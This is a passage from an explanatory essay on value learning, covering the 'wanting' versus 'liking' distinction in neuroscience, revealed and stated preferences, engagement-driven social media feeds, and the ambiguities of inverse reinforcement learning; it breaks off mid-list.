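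Byrnes's own theory could explain even that refusal by reward. He thinks people get a small reward from imagining others admiring them, and that this makes up much of pride. The woman may get some of that reward when she turns down the clinic. But the reward from pride would have to outweigh the reward from a lifetime of doses, which is hard to believe unless her value function accounts for most of her choice.

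Byrnes uses the example to illustrate goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system learns goals that depart from the reward function that trained it. A programmer who wrote the reward function and wanted it obeyed would see the woman's refusal as a fault, but she and most of her friends see it as good sense. In the pastry example, everyone can agree that the reward function is right and the desire is out of date. In the woman's case, the reward function still identifies what would reinforce her learning, but we need a further reason to follow it before we can call her refusal a mistake.

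### "Wanting" and "liking"

Out-of-date and over-generalized desires are both mistaken predictions of reward. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that motivation can separate from pleasure in a more basic way, because different brain systems produce them. They call the motivational pull of a reward, or of a cue for it, "wanting" or incentive salience, and they call the pleasure of receiving the reward "liking". They use quotation marks because they think both processes can occur without any conscious feeling.

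The idea came out of experiments that surprised Berridge and Robinson. In the 1980s they, like most neuroscientists, believed that dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge's group measured pleasure in rats by their facial reactions to taste. A sweet taste makes human babies lick their lips, and a bitter taste makes them gape and shake their heads. Apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. If dopamine produced pleasure, rats without it should stop reacting happily to sugar.

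*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Terry Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews experiments that used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths, the rats made the normal "liking" faces. They could also still learn to dislike the taste when it was paired with illness. Increasing dopamine made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed no more pleasure in eating it.

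A more disturbing experiment made rats "want" something painful. Rats normally touch an electrified rod once or twice, then avoid it. When researchers used light to activate neurons in the amygdala each time a rat encountered the rod, the rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Robinson and Berridge report that the shocks remained unpleasant and that stimulating this region does not increase "liking". Because the stimulation is artificial, the experiment proves only that a brain can work this way.

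Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that dopamine produces neither pleasure nor reward learning. The later blocking experiments count against the claim about learning, but the claim about pleasure has held up much better. Dopamine could well train value estimates and also produce "wanting" without being the source of pleasure.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

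If "wanting" were only a forecast based on past reward, a cue for something that had always been disgusting could not become attractive until the animal had tried the thing again and found it better. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with 12 rats. (Mike Robinson is not the Terry Robinson of the addiction theory.)

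During training, a metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and a 9% sodium chloride solution then flowed into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater. Sugar water followed the appearance of a second lever on the opposite wall, and nothing followed a third. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

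The experimenters then injected drugs that put the rats into a state of sodium deficiency, which laboratory rats never normally experience. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever the same as before and still ignored the third one. They tasted the salt again only afterwards, and made 40 times as many "liking" reactions to it as on any previous day. Several days later, with their sodium back to normal, the salt lever had lost much of its attraction, although the rats hadn't tasted a solution that strong in the meantime.

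The rats had only had bad experiences with the lever, so their attraction to it cannot have come from a stored estimate of its value. The experiment is weaker evidence that "wanting" and "liking" are separate, because the two changed together: over 80% of the rats also made "liking" faces at the salt lever before any salt arrived.

In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) had already proposed a formula for this kind of change. Leaving out the part that deals with later rewards, it is

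"wanting" = r + log κ

r is what the animal has learned about the cue, and κ represents the present state of its brain. In the state where the animal learned about the cue, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull of the cue equals its learned value. If that value is −1 and κ rises to 7.4, the natural logarithm of κ is 2 and the pull becomes +1. Multiplying r by κ wouldn't work, because it would make the salt lever even more repulsive. The formula describes the reversal but doesn't really explain it, because κ has to be large for the salt lever and unchanged for the sugar lever, and the formula doesn't specify where these values come from.

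A reward function that takes account of the body's needs, like Keramati and Gutkin's, could explain why the rats in the salt experiment suddenly "wanted" the lever. They had learned that the lever meant a salty taste, which is rewarding to an animal short of sodium. If the brain can apply its innate reward function to a taste it merely expects, the lever becomes attractive at once. On this reading, the experiment supports the idea of an innate reward function. The rats' learned values were out of date, but their "wanting" correctly anticipated what would reward them now.

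Balleine's hungry rats had to eat the new food before they would work harder for it, but the salt-deprived rats did not need any such experience. Mike Robinson and Berridge attribute the difference to the lever, which acted as a cue for salt and so could attract the rats directly, without their having to plan how to get salt. They cite earlier experiments in which rats newly short of sodium did not work for salt until they had tasted it again. In other experiments, rats pressed a lever more for salt straight away, but the lever may itself have been a cue.

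People may show a similar pattern. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, notes that people who are short of sodium for the first time sometimes feel slightly ill without craving salt. Once they come across salt, or something they associate with it, they can crave salt intensely enough to eat it by the handful.

It is less clear that dopamine caused the rats' change of behaviour. In a separate group of rats, the salt lever and the sodium deficiency together increased neural activity in several reward-related regions, including the one that contains dopamine neurons. But the researchers did not block dopamine to see whether the lever would lose its attraction. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a main target of those neurons, did not change the animals' appetite for salt. That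 experiment measured appetite for salt, not attraction to a cue, so it does not settle whether dopamine made the lever attractive.

### Evidence from people

People can rate how much they want something separately from how much they like it. In studies Berridge reviews, volunteers who took drugs that block dopamine receptors, or followed diets that reduce dopamine release, wanted less of the food, cocaine or heroin on offer but said they liked it as much as before. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they have become apathetic about most things. Raising dopamine with the drug L-Dopa does not make healthy people report more pleasure.

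Terry Robinson and Berridge apply the distinction to addiction. Repeated use of a drug, especially in binges, can make the dopamine system of a vulnerable person overreact to the drug and to cues for it. They call this sensitization, and it can last for years after the person stops. The theory predicts that "wanting" will grow while "liking" stays the same or declines. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it remained high and stable. The smoker can therefore be addicted whether or not she still enjoys cigarettes.

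Cues explain the timing of smokers' cravings. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during most of a long flight, when smoking is impossible, and begin to crave a cigarette as the plane nears its destination. Their need for nicotine has presumably been growing throughout the flight, so a shortage alone would not produce this pattern.

In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose had no detectable effect on their heart or blood pressure, and they said that both buttons were worthless and delivered only salt water. They still pressed the cocaine button more often. When the experimenter asked them about it, they often insisted that they had been trying both equally. A similar study found the same with morphine.

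Most research on addiction compares people who already differ in many ways, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Treating Parkinson's patients with medication is closer to an experiment. Without treatment, they are less likely than other people to develop addictions. Some modern Parkinson's drugs act directly on dopamine receptors, and patients who take them may develop powerful new urges to gamble, shop, eat or have sex. Terry Robinson and Berridge put the proportion of patients affected at up to 45%, while Berridge's earlier review gives 15% or more for compulsive behaviour. The urges typically fade when doctors reduce or stop the drug.

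Some patients also start to crave L-Dopa and take far more of it than their doctors prescribed, even visiting several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. They do not necessarily like it more than other patients do. In a brain-imaging study, the amount of dopamine L-Dopa released in such patients correlated with how compulsively they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it.

According to the same review, people also take drugs to relieve withdrawal, to fit in or for pleasure, and poor self-control contributes. Only 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted. Sensitization may explain the most compulsive cases without being the main reason most people use drugs.

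### Cue-triggered "wanting" and ordinary desire

In everyday English, the smoker wants a cigarette and also wants to quit. Berridge would classify these two desires differently. Her desire to quit has an explicit goal and depends on what she remembers, believes about smoking and expects to happen if she stops. It can last all day, and she can explain it. Her "wanting" for a cigarette comes in short bursts, when she sees a lighter or vividly imagines smoking, and it may conflict with everything she believes about her own interests.

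Another experiment with rats shows how closely "wanting" follows cues. Researchers injected amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, which kept dopamine high for about an hour, but the rats worked much harder only when a sound associated with sugar came on. The effect wore off within a minute or so after the sound stopped. Berridge suggests that something similar happened in Walter Mischel's marshmallow studies, in which children could have one marshmallow now or two later. They found it much harder to wait when they could see the marshmallows, although they presumably wanted two just as much in either case.

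The two kinds of motivation usually point the same way, and when they do, "wanting" gives a desire some of its urgency. A person whose "wanting" is weak may know that she enjoys concerts and still not buy a ticket. The timing of a purchase can help an AI tell an urge from a considered plan. If the smoker buys cigarettes only when she passes the kiosk and never orders them in advance, the sight of the kiosk probably explains her purchases better than any goal she has.

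### Do "wanting" and "liking" really separate?

Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist who has studied reward for decades, thinks the distinction between wanting and liking is largely a mistake. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he writes that normally "we want because we like". He argues that genes specify certain things as goals, such as a sweet taste, and that a single specification explains both why we work to get them and why we enjoy them. This is efficient, since a gene that made sugar pleasant without making animals seek it would be of little use.

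He also has an explanation for why motivation and pleasure can seem to differ. Someone has a 50% chance of winning some fruit juice worth 1 to her. Before she knows the result, her motivation reflects the expected value, 0.5. Afterwards, her pleasure is 1 if she gets the juice and 0 if she does not. The numbers differ because she has learned the outcome, and both are on a single scale of value.

His objections to the evidence are more specific. Animals still make the "liking" faces when only their brainstem is working, so the faces may be reflexes and a poor measure of how rewarding a food is. People's ratings of a food's pleasantness closely predict whether they will eat it. And an animal that keeps working for something it no longer likes may just be following a habit, which requires no desire for the outcome.

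Berridge's findings answer the point about reflexes fairly well. His group has found small areas in the rat's brain, each about a cubic millimetre, where injections of opioids and some other substances double or triple the "liking" reactions to sugar. Several are well above the brainstem, including in the cortex. The brainstem can evidently produce the faces on its own, but in a healthy animal other parts of the brain help control them. The studies of people don't use faces, and they also suggest the same separation.

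Habit cannot explain the salt experiment either, because the rats did the opposite of what they had practised. Terry Robinson and Berridge add that people with addictions often have to be very resourceful to find money and a seller, which is unlike a habit. This is a good argument that habit is not the whole explanation, but it is weaker evidence for "wanting", because someone with an ordinary, goal-directed desire for a drug would be resourceful too.

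Rolls's other arguments mostly concern what happens normally, and Berridge agrees that people normally want what they like. Even if a single set of genes specifies sugar as a goal, a drug or disease can affect how hard someone works for it without affecting how it tastes. Evidence from dopamine-blocking drugs and Parkinson's medication suggests that this happens. Rolls has a stronger case about the terminology. A rat's running to a lever shows that the lever attracts it, but not that the rat wants anything in the sense that the smoker wants to quit.

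### Which signal is the reward?

Whether people want things that don't reward them depends partly on what "reward" means, and these researchers use the word differently. Rolls defines a reward as anything an animal will work for. By that definition, the electrified rod was a reward for the rats that climbed a barrier to touch it, which is hard to reconcile with his view that we normally like what we want.

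Others would reserve the word "reward" for pleasure. By that definition, the rats without dopamine still get a reward from sugar placed in their mouths, even though they would starve if they had to get food themselves. Berridge avoids the choice by treating "wanting", "liking" and learning as three parts of reward. This fits the evidence best, but it leaves open which of the three signals an AI designer should promote.

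Butlin's definition picks out the signal that drives learning. It clearly implies that the pastry stopped being rewarding when the recipe changed, and that the addictive drug would be rewarding even to someone who sensibly refuses it. Its implication for the low dose of cocaine is stranger. The users could hardly have come to favour that button unless the drug's effects had taught them to, so the dose probably counts as a reward, even though they felt nothing and thought they had no preference. An assistant that served their reward functions would therefore have a reason to keep supplying a drug they could not tell from salt water.

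## Why do choices and stated preferences differ from what people want?

Designers who doubt that reward functions are a good target could have an assistant use people's choices or stated preferences instead. Both are easier to observe than anything in the brain, and social media companies already use both to decide what to show people. But a choice depends on what the person believes and which desire is strongest at that moment, and a stated preference depends on how the question is worded.

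### Revealed preference

In older economic theory, people's preferences, perhaps for whatever gives them the most pleasure, explain their choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting with choices instead. In revealed preference theory, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, a preference ordering is only a formal way of representing choices. "The commuter prefers tea to coffee" then means that she takes tea when she could have had coffee.

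Revealed preference theory can be wrong about a person, because it requires her choices to be consistent. If she takes tea when she could have had coffee, she must not take coffee the next day when the same drinks are on offer at the same prices. Suppose she also takes coffee over juice, and tea over juice. An economist can then describe her choices with a utility function, such as 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for juice, and predict that she will take the available drink with the highest number. The numbers 50, 4 and 1 would give the same predictions, so the size of the numbers doesn't measure how much she enjoys tea.

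Economists could use this approach to forecast the demand for tea from prices and past purchases, without a theory of pleasure or asking anyone what they wanted. They also had reasons to distrust people's answers. People can tell a researcher they would buy organic milk without having to pay for it, and that answer may please the researcher.

### Choices made on false beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), objects that choices come from beliefs as well as preferences, so nobody can infer a preference from a choice alone. Suppose the commuter wants decaf one afternoon because ordinary coffee keeps her awake. Someone has swapped the labels on the café's two flasks, so when she fills her cup from the one labelled "decaf", she gets ordinary coffee. An assistant that records what went into the cup will conclude that she prefers caffeine.

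A defender of revealed preference can reply that the assistant described her options badly, and that she chose "the flask labelled decaf". That fixes this case, but only because we know what she believed. A customer who had noticed the swap and wanted caffeine would have filled her cup from the same flask. To describe the options as a person sees them, the assistant needs to know her beliefs, which it can't learn from her choice alone.

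The commuter will discover her mistake when she can't sleep, but other false beliefs can shape someone's choices for years. A smoker might buy "light" cigarettes because she wrongly thinks they are safer. She is trying to protect her health, but her purchases make it look like she just prefers a milder cigarette.

### Commitment

The economist Amartya Sen raises another objection in *Rational Fools* (1977), where he distinguishes two ways that concern for others can affect a choice. His example, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), is learning that other people are being tortured. If the knowledge makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture would make you feel better. If you feel no worse but think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, your concern is commitment. Commitment matters more to Sen because it separates what a person chooses from what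 is good for her, which much of economics had assumed were the same.

Suppose the commuter stops going to her favourite bakery because it underpays its staff. She would still enjoy the pastries, and thinking about the staff doesn't make her mornings less pleasant. An assistant that took her choice as a sign of her tastes would conclude that she no longer liked almond pastries, and might stop mentioning other bakeries that sell them.

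Hausman would instead say that she prefers to go without the pastry, because he thinks a preference should be a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant, including her moral views. On this definition, commitment has helped to form her preference rather than overriding it. The disagreement is partly about words. On either definition, an AI that gives people what they choose will not always make them better off, and sometimes they don't want it to.

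*Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces a passage in which Sen complained more broadly that economists gave each person one preference ordering and expected it to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He wanted to add metarankings, which rank preference rankings. The smoker's preference ranking puts smoking first, but even on days when she buys a pack, her metaranking could favor a different ranking that puts not smoking first.

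### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) describes conflicts like the smoker's in terms of first-order desires, which are desires to do something, and second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Frankfurt compares three drug addicts. One hates his addiction and does not want to act on his craving. Another is happy with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which of his desires he acts on. If the craving is strong enough, all three take the drug, and an assistant that saw only their purchases could not tell them apart.

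Frankfurt also separates wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, but doesn't want to take it. An assistant that learned only that the doctor "wants to want the drug" could make the serious mistake of giving it to him.

Gary Watson replies in "Free Agency" (1975) that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If the smoker's craving doesn't show what she really wants, it is unclear why her desire to be rid of it should, and she might have a third-order desire about that second desire. Frankfurt answered that she can end the series by identifying decisively with one of her desires, but this doesn't explain why her identifying with it has any authority.

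Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, which means judging it worth doing or having. A mother exhausted by her screaming child may feel a sudden urge to drown it in the bath. She sees no reason to do so, not even one outweighed by other reasons. On Watson's account, a smoker's desire to quit represents what she really wants if it comes from her judgment about what is worthwhile. This account explains the mother's case better than a ranking of desires does, although Watson later accepted that people sometimes wholeheartedly do things they don't judge best.

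People also have preferences about their own beliefs. Stuart Armstrong, who works on value learning, describes a religious believer who wants to keep his faith and avoids sceptical arguments, but is sure that his god would protect him from doubt if he looked into them. He will say no if asked whether he wants to doubt his god, and yes if asked whether he wants to learn the truth. If his faith is mistaken, an assistant can't satisfy both answers. In another of Armstrong's examples, a person who knows that roller-coasters are safe rides them for the feeling of danger. The feeling conflicts with her belief, but she would not want an assistant to correct it.

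### What a utility function leaves out

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that utility functions cannot represent conflicts like these. In the standard theory, a preference is a black-box function that takes in the state of the person and the world and outputs a decision. This was useful to economists, who did not need to know the reasons for a purchase, but it gives the willing and unwilling addicts the same function, with 1 for taking the drug and 0 for going without.

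Sotala also cites a task called "Less Is More". A child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and knows that she will get the treats on the tray she does not point to. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five anyway, so they get two. If their choices revealed their preferences, these children would prefer fewer treats. The researchers didn't report how the children felt, but Sotala reasonably presumes they weren't pleased.

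An economist can answer part of the objection by counting mental states among the outcomes. If the unwilling addict would pay for a pill that removed his craving and the willing addict would refuse it even for free, a utility function could give "no craving" a high number for one and a low number for the other. But the economist would have to observe a choice that reveals the difference, and most people never face one. Even then, the function would contain only the final ranking, not the unwilling addict's struggle. This omission matters because, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, most standard techniques for aligning AI assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

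A black box also gives little help with new situations. American law once held that a landowner owned everything above his land, with no upper limit. After the invention of aeroplanes, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed, since otherwise every long flight could bring countless trespass suits. Sotala thinks the change was easy to accept because it took away little that landowners cared about. An AI that had recorded only the preference for unlimited ownership upwards, without the reasons for it, could not have worked out that the change would be acceptable. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes the related argument that an AI should infer some of a person's values from her other values as well as from her behaviour, and that simple utility functions have hidden this possibility.

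Sotala would replace preferences with something closer to the value function in reinforcement learning. He suggests that people value concepts that sum up situations where they have been rewarded, and that the good or bad feeling attached to a concept stores part of its learned value. He gives more weight to "liking" than to "wanting" because things we only "want" seem closer to compulsions, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

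### Problems with asking people

Asking people what they want can also mislead an assistant, because their answers change with the wording of the question. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

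Sometimes people have no preference ready and work one out when somebody asks. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of winning $10 and another a 10% chance of winning $80. In experiments with pairs like this, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began publishing in 1971, many people choose the safer bet but ask a higher price for the riskier one. Naming a price seems to draw their attention to the size of the prize. There may be no fact about which bet they preferred before the experimenter asked.

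Questioning people for longer can help reveal what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed some participants about what they wanted from their feed and gave others a structured form. Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to a baseline, and 29% preferred the baseline. Among those who used the form, 33% preferred the resulting feed and 28% preferred the baseline, a difference too small to show a real preference.

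People who state the same preference may mean different things by it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked them how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant that the AI should cite sources, others that it should follow experts, and others that it should include unpopular views. The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as top-of-mind responses, not considered positions.

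People also give answers that make them look good. To reduce this, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, had 20 young Americans design a news feed for an imaginary person instead of for themselves. The participants had said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The feeds they designed were of higher quality than one built to maximize engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. But what people think is suitable for a stranger may not be what they want themselves. We also can't tell from the study how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have one.

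Even an honest and careful answer can reflect poor options, because people may stop wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Similarly, a woman in a town with no college may sincerely say that she doesn't want to study, though she would have enrolled if the town had one. She also never looks for a course, so an assistant that relied on either her words or her choices would wrongly conclude that she is content without college.

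### What Twitter's algorithm chose

Most social media companies judge what users want mainly by engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent on a post, which they treat as a revealed preference. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the results of this approach match what users say they want.

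In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had picked for each user, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw both sets mixed together and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. The chronological set was a useful comparison because it reflected the users' own decisions about whom to follow.

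| What the researchers measured | Engagement-based tweets compared with chronological ones, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like these, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like these, political tweets only | −0.18 |

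If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means that the average engagement-based set was angrier than about 68% of the chronological sets. A difference of 0.06 means that users wanted the average engagement-based set more than only about 52% of the chronological sets. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. In a later independent experiment on X (formerly Twitter) by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), users assigned to the algorithmic feed engaged more, according to Nature Asia. So the algorithm made people use the site more, but they said they wanted the tweets it chose only very slightly more than the latest ones. For political tweets, they said they wanted the algorithm's choices less than the latest ones.

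Milli and colleagues built a third set for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choice. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the user's political opponents, and the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's choice. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, much of the hostility disappeared without favouring the user's side, but the researchers chose that rule, not the users.

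The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and about 18% of those who agreed to take part never completed the data collection. Milli and colleagues announced their main analyses in advance but, according to their 2023 preprint, ran out of money after collecting about 1,700 of the planned 2,000 pairs of timelines, which is unlikely to matter much. A more important limit is that the study compared users' answers with an algorithm's selections rather than with the same users' own clicks.

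In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and had a language model label the values expressed in posts. They compared each user's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts, using a correlation that is 1 when the order is the same and −1 when it is reversed. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts the user followed, and −0.15 for the values the algorithm favoured when it chose among those posts.

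Users' reposts matched their stated values fairly well, with correlations of 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans. Likes matched somewhat less well, and replies hardly at all (−0.07 and 0.06), as people often reply to posts they object to. Replies were only 6.8% of the engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users, especially Democrats, argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more. They have not tested this causally, and the engagement data come from only 149 people. Still, the results suggest that some of the gap arises because the algorithm treats critical replies as a sign that users want more of the same posts.

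### When more use means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that the gap between what people choose and what they want could arise even on a platform run only to benefit its users, rather than to profit from their engagement. They compare the platform to a party host. A guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the kind host refills it, while the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

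Their model gives each user two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, gets some value from each post and after a while has had enough. The impulsive self just reacts to the latest post, and if the post appeals to it, the user reads another one whatever the reflective self wants. Let *v* be the value of a post while the reflective self is still interested, *q* the chance after each post that it stays interested, and *p* the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. If the time spent on a post would be worth 1 elsewhere, then on average

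posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts that the reflective self wanted to read, and the second covers the extra posts, each of which wastes time worth 1. Suppose the commuter opens the app on the tram, with *v* = 1.3 and *q* = 0.9, so that she wants to read ten posts on average.

| Chance that a post hooks her (*p*) | Posts read | Benefit to her |
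|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

As the posts become more compulsive, she reads more and benefits less. In the last row, a visit would leave her worse off by 1, so she stops opening the app. A platform that measured only her reading time would see steady improvement and have no warning that she was about to leave.

She might also have read 13 posts because they had become more interesting. With *p* at 0 and *q* at about 0.92, she reads 13 posts and the benefit is 3.9. The platform can't tell from the number of posts, which is the same in both cases, whether she gained 3.9 or nothing. Posts that hook her may also be more valuable to her, in which case making them somewhat more compulsive could leave her better off. The platform needs other evidence, such as her answers to a survey.

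Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without proving, that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual preferences and that the impulsive self only interferes with them. That seems fair for potato chips, but a reflective self that regretted every idle minute would be a poor guide to what the commuter wants from her evenings.

### Is the stated preference the truer one?

For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to read them. They trained one recommendation system on each kind of answer and tested both on 6,488 new people. The system trained on ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the one trained on actual preferences was more likely to recommend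 a celebrity paternity scandal.

The main comparison covered 2,504 people for whom the two systems would have picked different articles. With the "actual" system, 52% chose to read the recommended article, compared with 40% with the "ideal" one. Readers also enjoyed the "actual" articles more, by 4.02 to 3.52 on a seven-point scale. But they felt better off after reading the "ideal" ones, by 3.91 to 3.20, and said they would pay about 19% more for the "ideal" service.

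Both systems learned from stated preferences, so the conflict in this experiment is between two kinds of self-report. The experiment also measured success mostly by self-report. Someone who thinks she ought to read about pensions will probably also say that reading about them did her good, whether or not she ever opens one. Her lower enjoyment is evidence against that, but the experiment doesn't establish how much weight to give it.

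Choices show what someone will give up to get a thing, which stated preferences don't. Many people who say they want to learn the piano, for example, would rather not spend their evenings practising. But stated preferences can cover options a person hasn't been offered yet, and they can include reasons. A commuter can explain that she avoids a bakery because of the wages it pays, which an assistant might never guess from her route to work.

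A person's choices and stated preferences may agree with each other and still differ from what the person wants, because both can depend on the same false belief. A man who thinks a supplement protects his heart buys it every month and says he wants it. If the supplement does nothing, an assistant that relies on either his purchases or his answers will keep ordering it, even though he wants a healthy heart.

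## Can an AI work out someone's reward function from what they do and say?

The man who buys a useless supplement wants a healthy heart, and an assistant would serve him better if it could infer that aim from his purchases. The main technical method for this kind of inference is inverse reinforcement learning, which takes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make it sensible. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000.

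Engineers often use the method to teach a machine a task from demonstrations. If the street closed, a machine that had inferred that the commuter wants coffee could find another route, while one that only copied her steps would be stuck. When the aim is to teach a task, the inferred reward function only has to produce good behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) distinguish this from using the method to find out what a person really wants. Value learning has the second aim, so it needs a function that describes her preferences accurately.

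### A summary of goals

This procedure produces a function that summarizes a person's goals in a way that makes her behaviour look rational. That function is not the innate learning signal that Butlin calls the human reward function. As *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* points out, the method strictly speaking recovers preferences, which the human reward function helped produce.

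Confusing the two leads to bad predictions. The woman who refuses a highly addictive drug behaves as if the drug had a large negative reward, so inverse reinforcement learning will infer one. If her doctor's software treated that number as a measure of how her brain learns, it might predict that she could safely take strong opioid painkillers. A neuroscientist who knew only that the drug would strongly reinforce her learning might make the opposite mistake and predict that she would accept it.

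The two functions also differ when someone's habits are out of date. While the commuter still buys the almond pastries she no longer enjoys, an AI infers a positive reward for them.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even as a summary of goals, the inferred function is ambiguous, because a reward function that gives 0 to everything fits any behaviour. If the commuter turns left at the corner every morning, the zero function fits, because turning left earns her as much as anything else would, but it would fit equally well if she turned right. Ng and Russell knew this, and early algorithms avoided the problem by looking for the reward function under which a person's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero function only by assuming that the person has a preference. If the commuter didn't mind which way she went, the algorithm would still infer a strong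 preference for turning left.

A less obvious ambiguity is called potential shaping. Attach any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for going from state s to state s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy stays the same because whatever the change adds on the way into a state, it subtracts on the way out. Suppose coffee is worth 10 to the commuter in the left-hand café and 6 in the right-hand one. She gets it one step after reaching the door, and γ is 0.9. From the corner, left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and right is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Now set Φ to 20 for the right-hand door and 0 everywhere else. Reaching that door adds 0.9 × 20 = 18. Going on to the counter subtracts 20 one step later, which is 18 when discounted back to the corner. Right is still worth 5.4, so she still turns left. An observer therefore can't tell from her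 walk whether arriving at the right-hand door would delight her and leaving it would hurt.

Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, so an assistant could use either function as long as nothing else changes. But they also show that no standard method can guarantee that the inferred function will still be right if the consequences of actions change. Watching the commuter in several towns would narrow the possibilities, provided she always did what was best for her.

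### Planners and rewards

People don't always do what is best for them. A learner that allows for mistakes has to work out both what a person wants and how she turns her wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between the two a planner. A planner p takes in a reward function R and produces a policy π, and it contains all of a person's rationality and all of her biases. The learner knows π and is looking for a pair that satisfies

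p(R) = π

Any reward function whatever can be R, because some planner will always turn it into the behaviour in question. Suppose the commuter turns left and buys coffee. Here are four explanations:

- She likes coffee and plans fairly sensibly.
- She wants nothing at all and follows a fixed routine.
- She acts only for immediate reward, and at every moment the thing she does is worth 1 to her and everything else is worth 0.
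- She hates coffee and reliably chooses what is worst for her.

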